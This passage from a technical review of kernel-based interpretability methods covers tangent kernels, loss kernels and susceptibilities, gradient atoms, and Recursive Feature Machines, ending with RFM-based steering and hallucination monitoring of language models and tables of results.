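The second block is better evidence because it emerges during training. Half of it consists of waves in a + b, which are less surprising because they span the same functions as the labels, and training usually aligns the tangent kernel with the labels. The other half, the waves in a − b, is more interesting because it matches something the network computes on the way to its answer, although the match doesn't show that the network uses waves to compute it.

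Pracher and colleagues found related changes in a different network, which used ordinary ReLU neurons and added numbers modulo 97. They averaged the tangent kernel over all inputs with the same correct answer to get a 97-by-97 matrix. Its leading eigenvectors became clearer waves between updates 3,000 and 20,000, though training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time. Waves are the expected eigenvectors whenever similarity depends only on the difference between two answers modulo 97, so their shape is weak evidence about the algorithm. But the data and architecture stayed the same, so training must have caused the change. Pracher and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the tangent kernel changed substantially before the network's representations did, and the changes in the representations tracked generalization more closely.

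### A transformer that picks its own frequencies

A transformer trained on the same task avoids part of this problem. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a model uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. The data and architecture therefore can't determine them in advance.

Lin trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs for p = 29. In the main run, the model used two of the 14 frequencies, k = 1 and k = 12, which Lin identified from the embedding weights. Each family therefore has four waves, two per frequency, so a perfect overlap is 4. Lin compared each family with the top five eigenvectors of each layerwise kernel.

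| Layer | Waves in a and b, added together | Waves in a + b |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output weights) | 3.86 | 0.12 |
| Feed-forward block, input weights | 3.89 | 0.05 |
| Feed-forward block, output weights | 3.90 | 0.02 |
| Unembedding | 0.02 | 3.97 |

Random directions scored between 0.10 and 0.16. The order of the layers fits the known algorithm, which first represents a and b separately and then combines them. The next four eigenvectors for the feed-forward output weights also matched the waves in a + b, with an overlap of 3.94.

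The pattern was weaker in four other runs, where the overlap in the attention layer ranged from 63% to 93% of the maximum. The lowest figure came from a run that had reached only 67% test accuracy when training stopped. The spectra of these runs mostly lacked sharp drops, so someone who didn't know the number of frequencies would have had trouble deciding how many eigenvectors to examine.

This is the best evidence that tangent-kernel eigenvectors can match features a network has learned, but it doesn't show that gradients are needed to find them. This transformer has no normalization, so the kernel for the unembedding is an activation kernel. The kernel for the feed-forward output weights is also an activation kernel, up to a constant factor for each pair of outputs. For a single output, uncentred PCA of the activations would give exactly the same eigenvectors in both cases.

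### Features in superposition

Earlier versions of the paper also tested the method on a toy model of superposition, which is trained to compress 50 input features into a smaller hidden layer and reconstruct them. Lin tried hidden layers of 10 and 40 neurons, and set each feature to zero in either 30% or 90% of cases. Superposition occurs mainly when features are rare. An activation kernel for ten neurons can't have more than ten nonzero eigenvalues, but a tangent kernel can have more because its gradients have one entry per parameter.

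The spectrum of the flattened kernel dropped at two points. The position of one drop matched the number of features the model could reconstruct, and the other drop came after eigenvalue 50. After a rescaling, the leading eigenvectors matched the 50 features nearly one to one, with and without heavy superposition.

The match depends on how the gradients are rescaled. The model's loss weighted each feature 0.8 times as much as the one before, and Lin multiplied the gradients to reflect this. The adjustment that follows from the theory shrinks the last feature's part of the kernel, relative to the first's, to about 0.00002 of its size. With that adjustment, the leading eigenvectors matched only the important features. The nearly complete match required a weaker adjustment, which shrinks that part to about 0.04. Lin chose the weaker adjustment by trying several values and comparing the results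 with the known features.

The test was also easier than finding hidden features in a real network. The model has one output for each feature, and the flattened kernel keeps the outputs separate, so the rows of the matrix already encode the number of features (50) and the identity of each one.

### Grammar in a small language model

Lin then tested Gemma-3-270M, a Google language model with 270 million parameters, on 1,024 windows of text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A program labelled each window by the grammar of the next word. The 14 labels were eight parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and six grammatical forms, such as plural and past tense.

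Lin used Lanczos iteration to compute 25 leading directions for each layer, and compared them with 25 from PCA on the activations. For each grammatical feature and each method, Lin used labelled examples to choose the best direction and tested it on other windows. Lin scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a random window with the feature scores higher than a random window without it.

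The tangent kernel did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 features. For nouns, its AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.964 for PCA, so it misordered 0.6% of pairs of a noun and a non-noun, while PCA misordered 3.6%. Lin repeated the test with three new samples of text. The tangent kernel scored higher in 36 of 41 comparisons, by about 0.03 on average, while PCA scored higher twice on punctuation and once each on conjunctions, plurals and the third person. The tangent kernel's best scores for nouns fell to between 0.959 and 0.969 but were still higher than PCA's.

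The advantage seems real, though its cause is less certain. The layerwise kernel multiplies activation similarity by the similarity of output gradients. Because the model's output is a prediction of the next word, those gradients naturally help a method detect properties of the next word. They might not help with properties that affect the output less directly, such as who is speaking in a story.

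Lin does not report the same test on a copy of Gemma with random weights. The modular-addition network shows why that control is needed. Even an untrained kernel is sensitive to what the inputs share, and in children's stories the last word of a window helps a lot in predicting the next one. In the example windows that Lin lists, the next word is almost always a noun, and most of the windows end in "the" or "her". A direction that detected only those endings would also score well on nouns. If random weights gave an AUROC close to 0.99, the result would mostly reflect the text. A much lower score would show that training had produced the match.

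### Finding the features without labels

The Gemma experiment used labels to choose the noun direction from hundreds of candidates, 25 per layer. This selection doesn't explain the high AUROC, because the final scores came from windows not used for the selection. The PCA direction was also chosen using labels. But a researcher without labels would have to examine all the candidates and guess what each one represents.

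Lin made a first attempt at interpreting directions without labels in the modular-addition network. The method starts with a random input and gradually changes it to maximize its score, Σᵢ uᵢK(xᵢ, x), on a chosen direction u. For a wave in b with frequency k, the resulting input had k peaks in the half that represents b, and someone who had never seen the algorithm might well have recognized a wave. However, Lin had already separated the directions by smoothness, which used the knowledge that the inputs lie on cycles, and few properties in a language model have such a convenient symmetry.

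### Whether the network uses the directions

Lin describes the evidence as correlational, since none of the experiments changes a direction to see whether the network's behaviour changes with it. The most obvious intervention would be uninformative. An eigenvector u corresponds to a direction v = Jᵀu/√λ in the space of parameters. Moving the parameters a small distance ε along v changes the outputs by

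εJv = ε√λ · u

The outputs change in the pattern of u by construction. This would happen in an untrained network too, so it isn't evidence that a trained network uses the feature to compute its answers.

A more useful test would be to remove a direction from the activations. If the direction carries Gemma's information about nouns, removing it should make the model worse at predicting nouns in new text and leave its other predictions mostly intact. Singh and colleagues did something similar with image classifiers, using eigenvectors of the activation covariance instead of the tangent kernel. For each class, they kept the eigenvectors uᵢ with the largest values of λᵢ(β·uᵢ)², where β contains the final layer's weights for that class, and projected β onto them. On four image data sets, this consistently made the networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, including networks already trained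 to resist them.

Tsilivis and Kempe had less success when they kept only the robust tangent-kernel features of ordinary classifiers. The resulting classifiers were either inaccurate or still easy to fool. The two results are compatible, since removing fragile directions can make a network somewhat more robust without making an ordinary classifier robust.

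## Kernels built from losses and training gradients

The tangent kernel compares the gradients of a network's outputs. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compare the losses instead. They perturb the trained parameters at random, favouring perturbations that keep the overall loss low, and record the loss on each labelled input. The *loss kernel* is the covariance of two inputs' losses across the perturbed networks:

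K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

Here ℓ(z; w) is the loss on input z with parameters w. The covariance is positive if perturbations that raise the loss on one input tend to raise it on the other. Covariance matrices never have negative eigenvalues, so the covariance is a valid kernel. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which Adam and colleagues use for most of their analysis.

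The perturbed parameters have a probability density proportional to

exp(−βL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²)

where w* contains the trained parameters and L is the total training loss. A larger β favours low loss more strongly, and a larger γ keeps w closer to w*.

### From covariances to gradients

If a perturbation δ is small, the loss on z changes by about ∇ℓ(z)·δ. Suppose the perturbation is isotropic, meaning that the entries of δ are independent and all have variance σ². Each parameter then adds σ² times the product of the two matching gradient entries to the covariance, so

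K(z, z′) ≈ σ² ∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′)

With one output and squared error, ∇ℓ(z) = (f(x) − y)∇f(x), so the approximation is the tangent kernel multiplied by σ² and by the errors on the two inputs. If the network fits an input perfectly, the loss gradient for that input is zero, and so are all its entries in the approximate kernel.

The loss kernel itself keeps such inputs, because perturbations still raise their loss. Suppose the network in the four-input example outputs half of neuron 1's activation. This gives 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, which matches the labels exactly, so all the loss gradients are zero. If we perturb only the two output weights, with isotropic Gaussian noise, the loss kernel is

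K(z, z′) = ½σ⁴(∇f(x)·∇f(x′))²

where the inner products are the entries of the original Gram matrix. Cat and truck have an inner product of −5, so their value is 12.5σ⁴, the same as for cat with itself, and their correlation is 1. For cat and dog the correlation is only 9/25, or 0.36. The network gives cat and truck opposite outputs, but their activation vectors are exact opposites, so any change to the weights damages both predictions equally. A high correlation therefore means that two inputs are sensitive to the same changes in the parameters, and they may still get very different outputs.

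Requiring a low loss changes the result again. The total loss is four times as sensitive to neuron 1's weight as to neuron 2's, so perturbations to neuron 1's weight have to be smaller. As β grows, the correlation between cat and dog falls from 0.36 to 0.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, derive the general first-order rule. They use the same covariances to predict how giving one training example more weight would change the loss on another. To first order, the covariance is

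K(z, z′) ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z′)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Directions in which the loss curves steeply count for less. When γ is much larger than the curvature, this reduces to the plain inner product, with σ² = 1/γ.

Kreer and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 image classifier on random subsets of the data and tested how well different methods predicted the resulting losses. The covariances predicted them better than plain gradient similarity did, and about as well as EK-FAC, a standard approximation to the curvature-weighted formula. Much of the gain over plain gradients may therefore come from the curvature rather than from effects that only larger perturbations reveal. When they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, the covariances did worse than EK-FAC, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

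### Estimating the kernel by sampling

Both groups sample the perturbed parameters with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start a chain at the trained parameters w*.
2. At each step, compute the average loss gradient g on a random batch of training data. Change w by −(ε/2)(nβg + γ(w − w*)) and add Gaussian noise with variance ε to every parameter. Here ε is the step size and n is the number of training examples.
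3. Discard the early steps. At each later draw, run the perturbed network on all the inputs of interest and store their losses.
4. Compute the covariances of the stored losses over the draws from all chains.

For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Adam and colleagues used 15 chains with 500 draws each, which took three hours on four A100 GPUs. A matrix estimated from 7,500 draws has at most 7,499 nonzero eigenvalues. Even if the draws were independent, sampling noise would typically give two unrelated images a correlation of about 0.01, positive or negative. Successive draws in a chain resemble each other, so the real noise is larger, and weak correlations and small eigenvalues are unreliable.

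### Two tests with known answers

If two groups of inputs depend on separate sets of parameters, the density above splits into one factor for each set. The two sets then vary independently, so the covariance between the groups is zero. Adam and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on both addition and division modulo 97, then looked for this effect using 10,000 inputs, half from each task.

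Covariances between tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the correlations showed a cluster for each task and a small extra cluster for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero. However, the tasks used separate vocabularies, so each had its own input embeddings, which made the tasks easier to separate. Zero covariance also doesn't prove that the tasks use separate parameters, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know enough about the transformer's mechanisms to check.

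In the other test, they trained Inception-v1, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with 1,000 deliberately mislabelled images. The variance of an image's loss, which is its diagonal entry in the kernel, averaged 2.14 for mislabelled images and 1.11 for the rest. This variance distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.958. Mislabelled images probably also have larger gradients, so a score that takes less compute might work as well.

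### ImageNet and the WordNet hierarchy

In the ImageNet study, Adam and colleagues also tested whether the kernel groups images by meaning. For each of the 10,000 validation images, they found the 30 most correlated images from other classes and compared the labels' places in the WordNet hierarchy. These neighbours shared a WordNet category more often than expected by chance, especially at intermediate levels of the hierarchy. On a map of the correlations, animals were separate from objects, and dogs, birds and insects each had their own region. Some neighbours only looked alike, such as a fluffy coat and fluffy animals.

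Leaving out images from the same class was essential because noise in the output weights for "goldfish", for example, raises or lowers the loss on all goldfish images together, whatever the network has learned. In an untrained network, ten steps of sampling were enough to recover every image's label. This artefact doesn't explain the wider hierarchy, because an untrained network's output weights contain no information about which classes are related. The map showed almost no structure before training, a rough split between animals and objects by step 710, and a cluster of dogs by step 1,388. Training must therefore have produced the hierarchy, although plain gradients or activations might reveal it too.

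The sampling settings also affected which similarities appeared. At γ = 100, an image's neighbours tended to share its colours, while at γ = 1,300, colour mattered much less and WordNet categories mattered much more. Kernels with γ of about 900 or more were similar to one another, as measured by CKA, but the colour-based and category-based similarities both describe the same trained network. Anyone who chooses γ because the resulting kernel agrees with WordNet can't then count that agreement as evidence.

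### How parts of a model respond to a data shift

The loss kernel treats the network as a whole, whereas a *susceptibility* measures how one part of it responds to a small shift in the data. *Patterning* (2026) describes susceptibility as a form of linear response.

Suppose we shift the data by a small fraction h towards one token y in one context x. The average loss L̄ becomes L̄ + h(ℓ − L̄), where ℓ is the loss on that token. The average of any quantity φ over the perturbed parameters then changes at a rate proportional to −Cov(φ, ℓ − L̄). We can therefore calculate this change using parameter samples for the original data.

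For a component C, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), let φ_C be the rise in average loss when only C's weights move. The susceptibility of C to the token is

χ_C = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L̄)

Roughly, a negative value means that when changes to C harm the model's predictions overall, they harm this prediction even more. Each token has a vector of susceptibilities, one for each component, and the inner products of these vectors are a kernel. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out, susceptibilities describe an idealized distribution of parameters, not what happens when training continues.

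### Clusters in Pythia models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibilities for 32 components of Pythia-14M on 780,000 tokens of text. They linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and searched for groups with few links to outside tokens, which gave 510 clusters.

Many clusters grouped tokens by function. Asterisks used for multiplication and those used for emphasis were in different clusters, as were opening and closing quotation marks. Conversely, the variable names h, u, y, o and w shared a cluster when they followed a multiplication sign. The researchers checked 30 random clusters, and in most of them one description fitted more than 90% of the members.

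About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M. The large number of candidate features, about 98,000, makes these matches weaker evidence. Seven of the twelve groups the paper highlights contain a single token in similar contexts, and a feature that detects that token could match such a group.

Gordon and colleagues also tested five larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters from Pythia-14M held together in all five, with fewer links to tokens outside them than random sets of tokens had. Clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because larger models are harder to sample. The clusters are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one small model. But all the models were trained on the same text, and patterns in that text could keep the clusters together even if the models process them differently.

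In a control experiment, the researchers removed the low-loss requirement and used only Gaussian noise. They found 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The first principal component accounted for 87% of the variance, up from 71%, so the components' responses were less distinct. The shape of the loss therefore contributes to the clustering, though noise alone still produces hundreds of clusters. The method is also compute-intensive, with each run using 16 to 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days.

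The paper's title refers to an analogy with molecules, which absorb light at frequencies that match their normal modes, the patterns in which a whole molecule vibrates. Gordon and colleagues define modes of the data as the singular vectors of a table that gives the next-token probabilities for every context. In their toy example, one mode contrasts contexts that lead to a capitalized word with contexts that lead to a new line. They prove that a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the responses to these modes, minus a constant, so tokens with similar weights have similar susceptibilities.

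That a cluster corresponds to one dominant mode is only a hypothesis, because nobody knows the full table of probabilities for real text. The modes depend on the text alone, so interpretable clusters could reveal more about the text than about the model. Gordon and colleagues suggest using susceptibilities in reverse, to find changes in the training data that would alter a chosen part of the model. Changes that worked as predicted would be much stronger evidence than interpretable clusters.

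### Whether the samples stay near the trained network

The sampler is supposed to explore networks that behave much like the trained one. Ji, Wang and Sun checked this for Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). They perturbed the whole model or single components and tested whether the predictions stayed nearly the same. Under standard settings, with γ = 100, no chain ended with its predictions preserved. The weights typically moved by three to seven times their usual size, depending on the step size.

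Keeping the chains close required a γ of about 700,000, at which the loss had almost no effect on the samples. This leaves small isotropic noise, for which the loss kernel is σ² times the inner product of the gradients. Ordinary gradients give that product directly, so sampling would be a slow way to calculate it.

Ji and colleagues tested the sampler for a different purpose, to estimate the effective number of parameters that the data constrain. Gordon and colleagues used γ = 300 and a modified sampler, and their control experiment shows that the loss did affect their results. The finding may therefore not carry over exactly, but studies of large language models should still report how much the perturbed networks' predictions change.

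### Splitting training gradients into sparse parts

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, avoids sampling altogether by working with gradients at the trained parameters. The experiment used Gemma-3 4B after fine-tuning 2.2 million added parameters on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The method has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each document, here one instruction and its response.
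2. In each of the 136 fine-tuned modules, keep the gradient's components along the 50 directions of highest estimated curvature. Divide each component by the square root of the curvature in its direction.
3. Rescale each resulting vector to length 1, and learn a dictionary of 500 directions, called atoms, such that a few atoms approximately reconstruct each vector.
4. Score each atom's *coherence*, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use it most.
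5. Convert the atoms back into directions in parameter space.

After the second step, the inner product of two gradients is weighted by inverse curvature, much as in the first-order formula for the loss kernel. The atoms don't have to be perpendicular, unlike the eigenvectors of that Gram matrix, and each document uses only a few of them.

The clearest atoms corresponded to types of task, not topics. The five with a coherence above 0.5 covered short factual answers, grammar correction, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and classification into several categories. Only 43 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.1, and Rosser considers most of the others noise or overly broad mixtures. The process took about 25 minutes, not counting the time spent estimating the curvature.

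### Steering with the atoms

Rosser then added five of the atoms to the model's parameters, and also subtracted them, at five strengths. For each atom, a program counted how many of 100 responses showed the expected behaviour. The table gives the highest and lowest rates over all strengths and both directions.

| Behaviour | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
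| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

The rise in bulleted lists is the most convincing result, since random damage to a model is unlikely to produce it. The falls are weaker evidence because damage can also suppress a behaviour, and the model became incoherent when Rosser changed the yes/no atom too strongly. Rosser doesn't report results for random directions of the same size, which would help distinguish a specific effect from general damage. With 100 responses, each rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. The highest of ten rates will usually be somewhat above its true value, so the smallest increases could be due to chance.

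Coherence was a poor predictor of which atoms would work. The atom for bulleted lists had one of the lowest coherence scores of the five but the largest effect.

Even the strong result doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for bulleted lists. The atom comes from gradients that documents with bulleted lists share, so moving the parameters along it in the right direction is like training a little more on those documents. That should produce more bulleted lists regardless of how the model generates them.

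## Kernel machines that learn which directions matter

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its parameters shows how training would change the output, while the gradient with respect to its input shows which input changes would affect the output. Averaging the outer products of the input gradients gives a matrix whose eigenvectors are directions in input space, ranked by their eigenvalues according to how strongly the output responds to changes along them.

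### The average gradient outer product

Let f be any differentiable predictor with one output, and let ∇f(x) now be its gradient with respect to the input x. The *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) over n inputs is

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

For a unit vector z, zᵀGz is the average of (∇f(xᵢ)·z)², the squared rate at which the output changes as the input moves along z. The leading eigenvector of G is the direction with the highest such average. To study a hidden layer, we replace x with the activations entering that layer and f with the part of the network from that layer to the output.

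G also shares its nonzero eigenvalues with a Gram matrix. If J is the matrix with one input gradient per row, then G = JᵀJ/n and the Gram matrix is JJᵀ/n, whose entries are the gradients' inner products divided by n.

For f(x) = sin(x₁), where x has two coordinates, the gradient is (cos x₁, 0), so only the top-left entry of the outer product, cos²x₁, can be nonzero. If x₁ is spread evenly from −π to π, that entry averages ½. The leading eigenvector of the averaged matrix is (1, 0), and the x₂ direction has an eigenvalue of 0 however much x₂ varies. PCA can give nearly the opposite answer. The variance of x₁ is about 3.3, so if x₂ is independent of x₁ and has a variance of 100, the first principal component is the x₂ axis, with 97% of the variance.

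The two methods can also agree. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers whose gradient at each training input is parallel to that input. The AGOP is then a weighted sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ, and uncentred PCA uses the same sum with equal weights.

A high sensitivity doesn't always mean that a direction matters much. If f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(20x₂) and x₂ is spread evenly over whole periods, G has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The leading eigenvector points along the x₂ axis, although the x₂ term never adds or subtracts more than 0.1. The ranking also depends on units, since switching x₂ from metres to centimetres divides its diagonal entry by 10,000.

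### Recursive Feature Machines

A Gaussian kernel on raw inputs gives a difference in x₂ the same weight as an equal difference in x₁, even if the labels depend only on x₁. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use the AGOP to correct this. Their *Recursive Feature Machine* (RFM) works as follows:

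1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix.
2. Build the Gram matrix K of the training inputs with a kernel that measures distance through M, such as k(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))/L), where L is the bandwidth.
3. Fit the labels y by kernel regression: solve Kα = y and set f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x).
4. Compute the AGOP of f on the training inputs, and make it (or a power of it, such as its square root) the new M.
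5. Return to step 2, and repeat for a set number of rounds.

If the regression recovered sin(x₁) exactly, the new distance would be |x₁ − z₁|/√2, which doesn't depend on x₂. In practice, the first fit also depends somewhat on x₂, but the next round already gives x₂ less weight. The labels therefore reshape the kernel, much as training reshapes a network's tangent kernel in the feature-learning regime.

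Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, ran RFMs on inputs with 50 coordinates, each either positive or negative with equal probability. The label depended only on the sign of the product of two, three or four of them. PCA can't pick out the relevant coordinates because all 50 have the same variance, and no single coordinate is correlated with the label. The RFM's matrix M nevertheless concentrated on the relevant ones. The gain on ordinary data is smaller. On 120 tabular data sets, RFMs averaged 85.1% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for kernel regression with a fixed Laplace kernel.

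### Whether network layers follow the AGOP

Radhakrishnan and colleagues designed the algorithm to imitate what they believe neural networks do. If a layer has weights W, the squared length of Wz is zᵀWᵀWz, so the matrix WᵀW records how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input. Their conjecture, the *neural feature ansatz*, is that in a trained network

WᵀW ∝ G^α

for some positive power α, where G is the AGOP for the activations entering that layer. The layer would then amplify the directions that most affect the output.

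They trained fully connected networks to recognize traits such as smiles and neckties in photographs of faces. On four such tasks, the correlation between the entries of the two matrices in the first layer was 0.97 or higher. On 121 tabular tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85. Correlations were higher in narrower networks and in networks with small starting weights, two conditions that favour feature learning.

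The AGOP also exposed a shortcut in a network that detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy. The network's output was most sensitive to pixels around the eyes, and edits to the test photographs gave direct evidence that it relied on the eyes. Giving every face the same lips lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

The correlations are weaker evidence for the ansatz than they look, because part of the agreement follows from the chain rule. If f(x) = g(Wx), then ∇f(x) = Wᵀ∇g(Wx), so G = WᵀBW, where B is the average outer product of g's gradients. Whenever B is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, G is nearly proportional to WᵀW, whatever the network has learned. In a five-layer linear network that Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) describe in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and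 G^(1/5) was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000.

For linear networks the ansatz is a theorem, and the power depends on depth. Suppose f(x) = aᵀWx and the two layers are *balanced*, meaning that WWᵀ = aaᵀ. Then

G = WᵀaaᵀW = WᵀWWᵀW = (WᵀW)²

and so WᵀW = G^½. Tansley and colleagues prove that with L balanced layers the power is 1/L. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps balanced layers balanced, and weight decay gradually balances layers that start out unbalanced.

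Nonlinear networks can violate the ansatz. Tansley and colleagues consider the function max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), which a network with two ReLU neurons computes exactly if W is set to the identity matrix. WᵀW is then also the identity, so it weights all directions equally. If the inputs fall equally often in the four quadrants, G has ½ on its diagonal and ¼ elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are ¾ along (1, 1) and ¼ along (1, −1), so every positive power of G gives more weight to (1, 1) and cannot be proportional to WᵀW.

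Yet the correlation between the entries of the two matrices is 1 here, because adding the same constant to every entry of one matrix doesn't change the correlation. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean that the matrices are proportional. Tansley and colleagues add that extra neurons with no effect on the output can make the ansatz hold. For example, adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and output weight 0 changes WᵀW to 4G.

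Boix-Adsera and colleagues replace the conjecture with a relation that must hold once training with weight decay has converged. At that point the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero:

λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, hᵢ is the vector entering the layer for input i, and gᵢ is the gradient of that input's loss with respect to Whᵢ. Multiplying by Wᵀ and rearranging gives

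WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (Wᵀgᵢ)hᵢᵀ

In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the right-hand side generally matched WᵀW more closely than the AGOP did. In some specially constructed training settings, the AGOP was nearly uncorrelated with WᵀW. For a common class of kernels, the matrices from the two rules are weighted sums of the same terms, which helps explain why the AGOP usually works. An RFM that used the new rule averaged 85.2% on the tabular data sets, almost the same as with the AGOP.

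### Grokking without a neural network

In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues show that grokking doesn't require a neural network or gradient descent. They trained RFMs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61, mostly with the kernel (xᵀMx′)². They encoded the input numbers as in Lin's network.

Kernel regression fits the training data exactly, so the training error was zero in every round. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. The test loss was also flat at first, even when measured only on the output for the correct answer.

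The matrix M had been changing steadily all along. For addition, the block linking the two numbers became circulant, like the similarity matrix for the months, so its eigenvectors are waves like those that networks learn on this task. For multiplication, the pattern appeared only after the researchers reordered the numbers as successive powers of 2. Modulo 5, for instance, that order is 1, 2, 4, 3, and multiplying by 2 moves each number one place along the list, so multiplication behaves like addition.

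Mallinar and colleagues tested whether this structure was enough by transforming the inputs with random circulant matrices. Ordinary kernel machines, which can't change their kernel, then learned modular arithmetic easily, and neural networks needed much less training. A suitable change in the kernel is therefore enough to produce the sudden improvement, but the experiment doesn't prove that networks make this change by following the AGOP.

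Two measures of M improved gradually while test accuracy was still near zero. One measured how far the blocks of M were from circulant, and the other compared the current M with the AGOP of the fully trained model. Neither could be used to predict the jump in accuracy on an unfamiliar task, because the first requires knowing the structure in advance and the second requires the fully trained model.

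### Concept directions in language models

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, published in *Science* in February 2026, applies RFMs to the activations of language models. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the study covered 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on one A100 GPU. The researchers observed that newer and larger models were easier to steer.

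Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an earlier version of the study, describe the method:

1. Collect prompts with labels, such as 1 for text that contains a false statement and 0 for text that doesn't. Record the activation vector of the last token at every layer.
2. At each layer, train an RFM to predict the label from this vector.
3. Take the leading eigenvectors of the RFM's AGOP as that layer's concept directions.
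4. To monitor the concept, project new activations onto the directions from all layers, and train a final predictor on the resulting numbers.
5. To steer the model, add a multiple of each layer's leading direction to the activations of every token.

The AGOP in step 3 describes the RFM, not the language model. The AGOP's eigenvectors show which activations the RFM uses to predict the label, but the language model might not use them. Steering can test whether they affect the language model's output.

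For monitoring, the researchers compared RFMs with linear and logistic regression on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy at detecting hallucinations, meaning fabricated or false statements, except in the last column, which measures how well each method sorted user questions into six categories that tend to cause hallucinations.

| Method | HaluEval, question answering | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
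|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, RFM | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| All layers, linear regression | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| All layers, logistic regression | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| Best single layer, RFM | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Best single layer, logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% | 67.9% |

An RFM was part of the best method on every data set, but its lead over the best ordinary regression was small. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the lead was smaller than the variation in accuracy between random splits of the data, which was about four to six points. Using the activations at all made a larger difference than choosing an RFM over regression. When the researchers asked the models directly whether a HaluEval answer was hallucinated, Llama was right 60.0% of the time and GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, 65.2%.

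Steering separated the methods more clearly on some tasks. Beaglehole and colleagues asked two models to restate a Python program and steered them towards JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the results. RFM directions did best overall, while PCA directions produced no valid translations. The researchers also ran 15 top-rated programs, and 14 worked without changes. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well.

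They also trained RFMs on product reviews rated from one to five. Changing the steering strength then moved the ratings in model-written reviews through intermediate values, instead of only switching them between good and bad.

Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that directions for detecting a concept can also be used to produce it. Suppose English texts have activations centred on (0, 0) and Chinese texts on (1, 10), with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the first axis and 10 along the second. A good detector would rely almost entirely on the first axis, where the groups are ten standard deviations apart. But moving the English mean by 1 along that axis would leave it 10 units from the Chinese mean on the second. Adding the difference between the two means, (1, 10), would close the gap on both axes.

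### Comparisons with simpler directions

That difference between means is also the simplest direction to compute. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, compared it with RFM and logistic regression directions on 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation and changes of style. They first used the same steering strength for every token, then let the strength depend on the activations through a linear formula trained on ten example answers per task. The table gives the average success rate over the 11 tasks.

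| Strength | Direction | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | RFM | 51.3% | 65.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Fixed | Logistic regression | 55.1% | 66.3% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Fixed | Mean difference | 46.8% | 69.0% | 75.9% | 74.6% |
| Fixed | Random | 22.9% | 32.0% | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| Learned | RFM | 58.9% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| Learned | Logistic regression | 58.9% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
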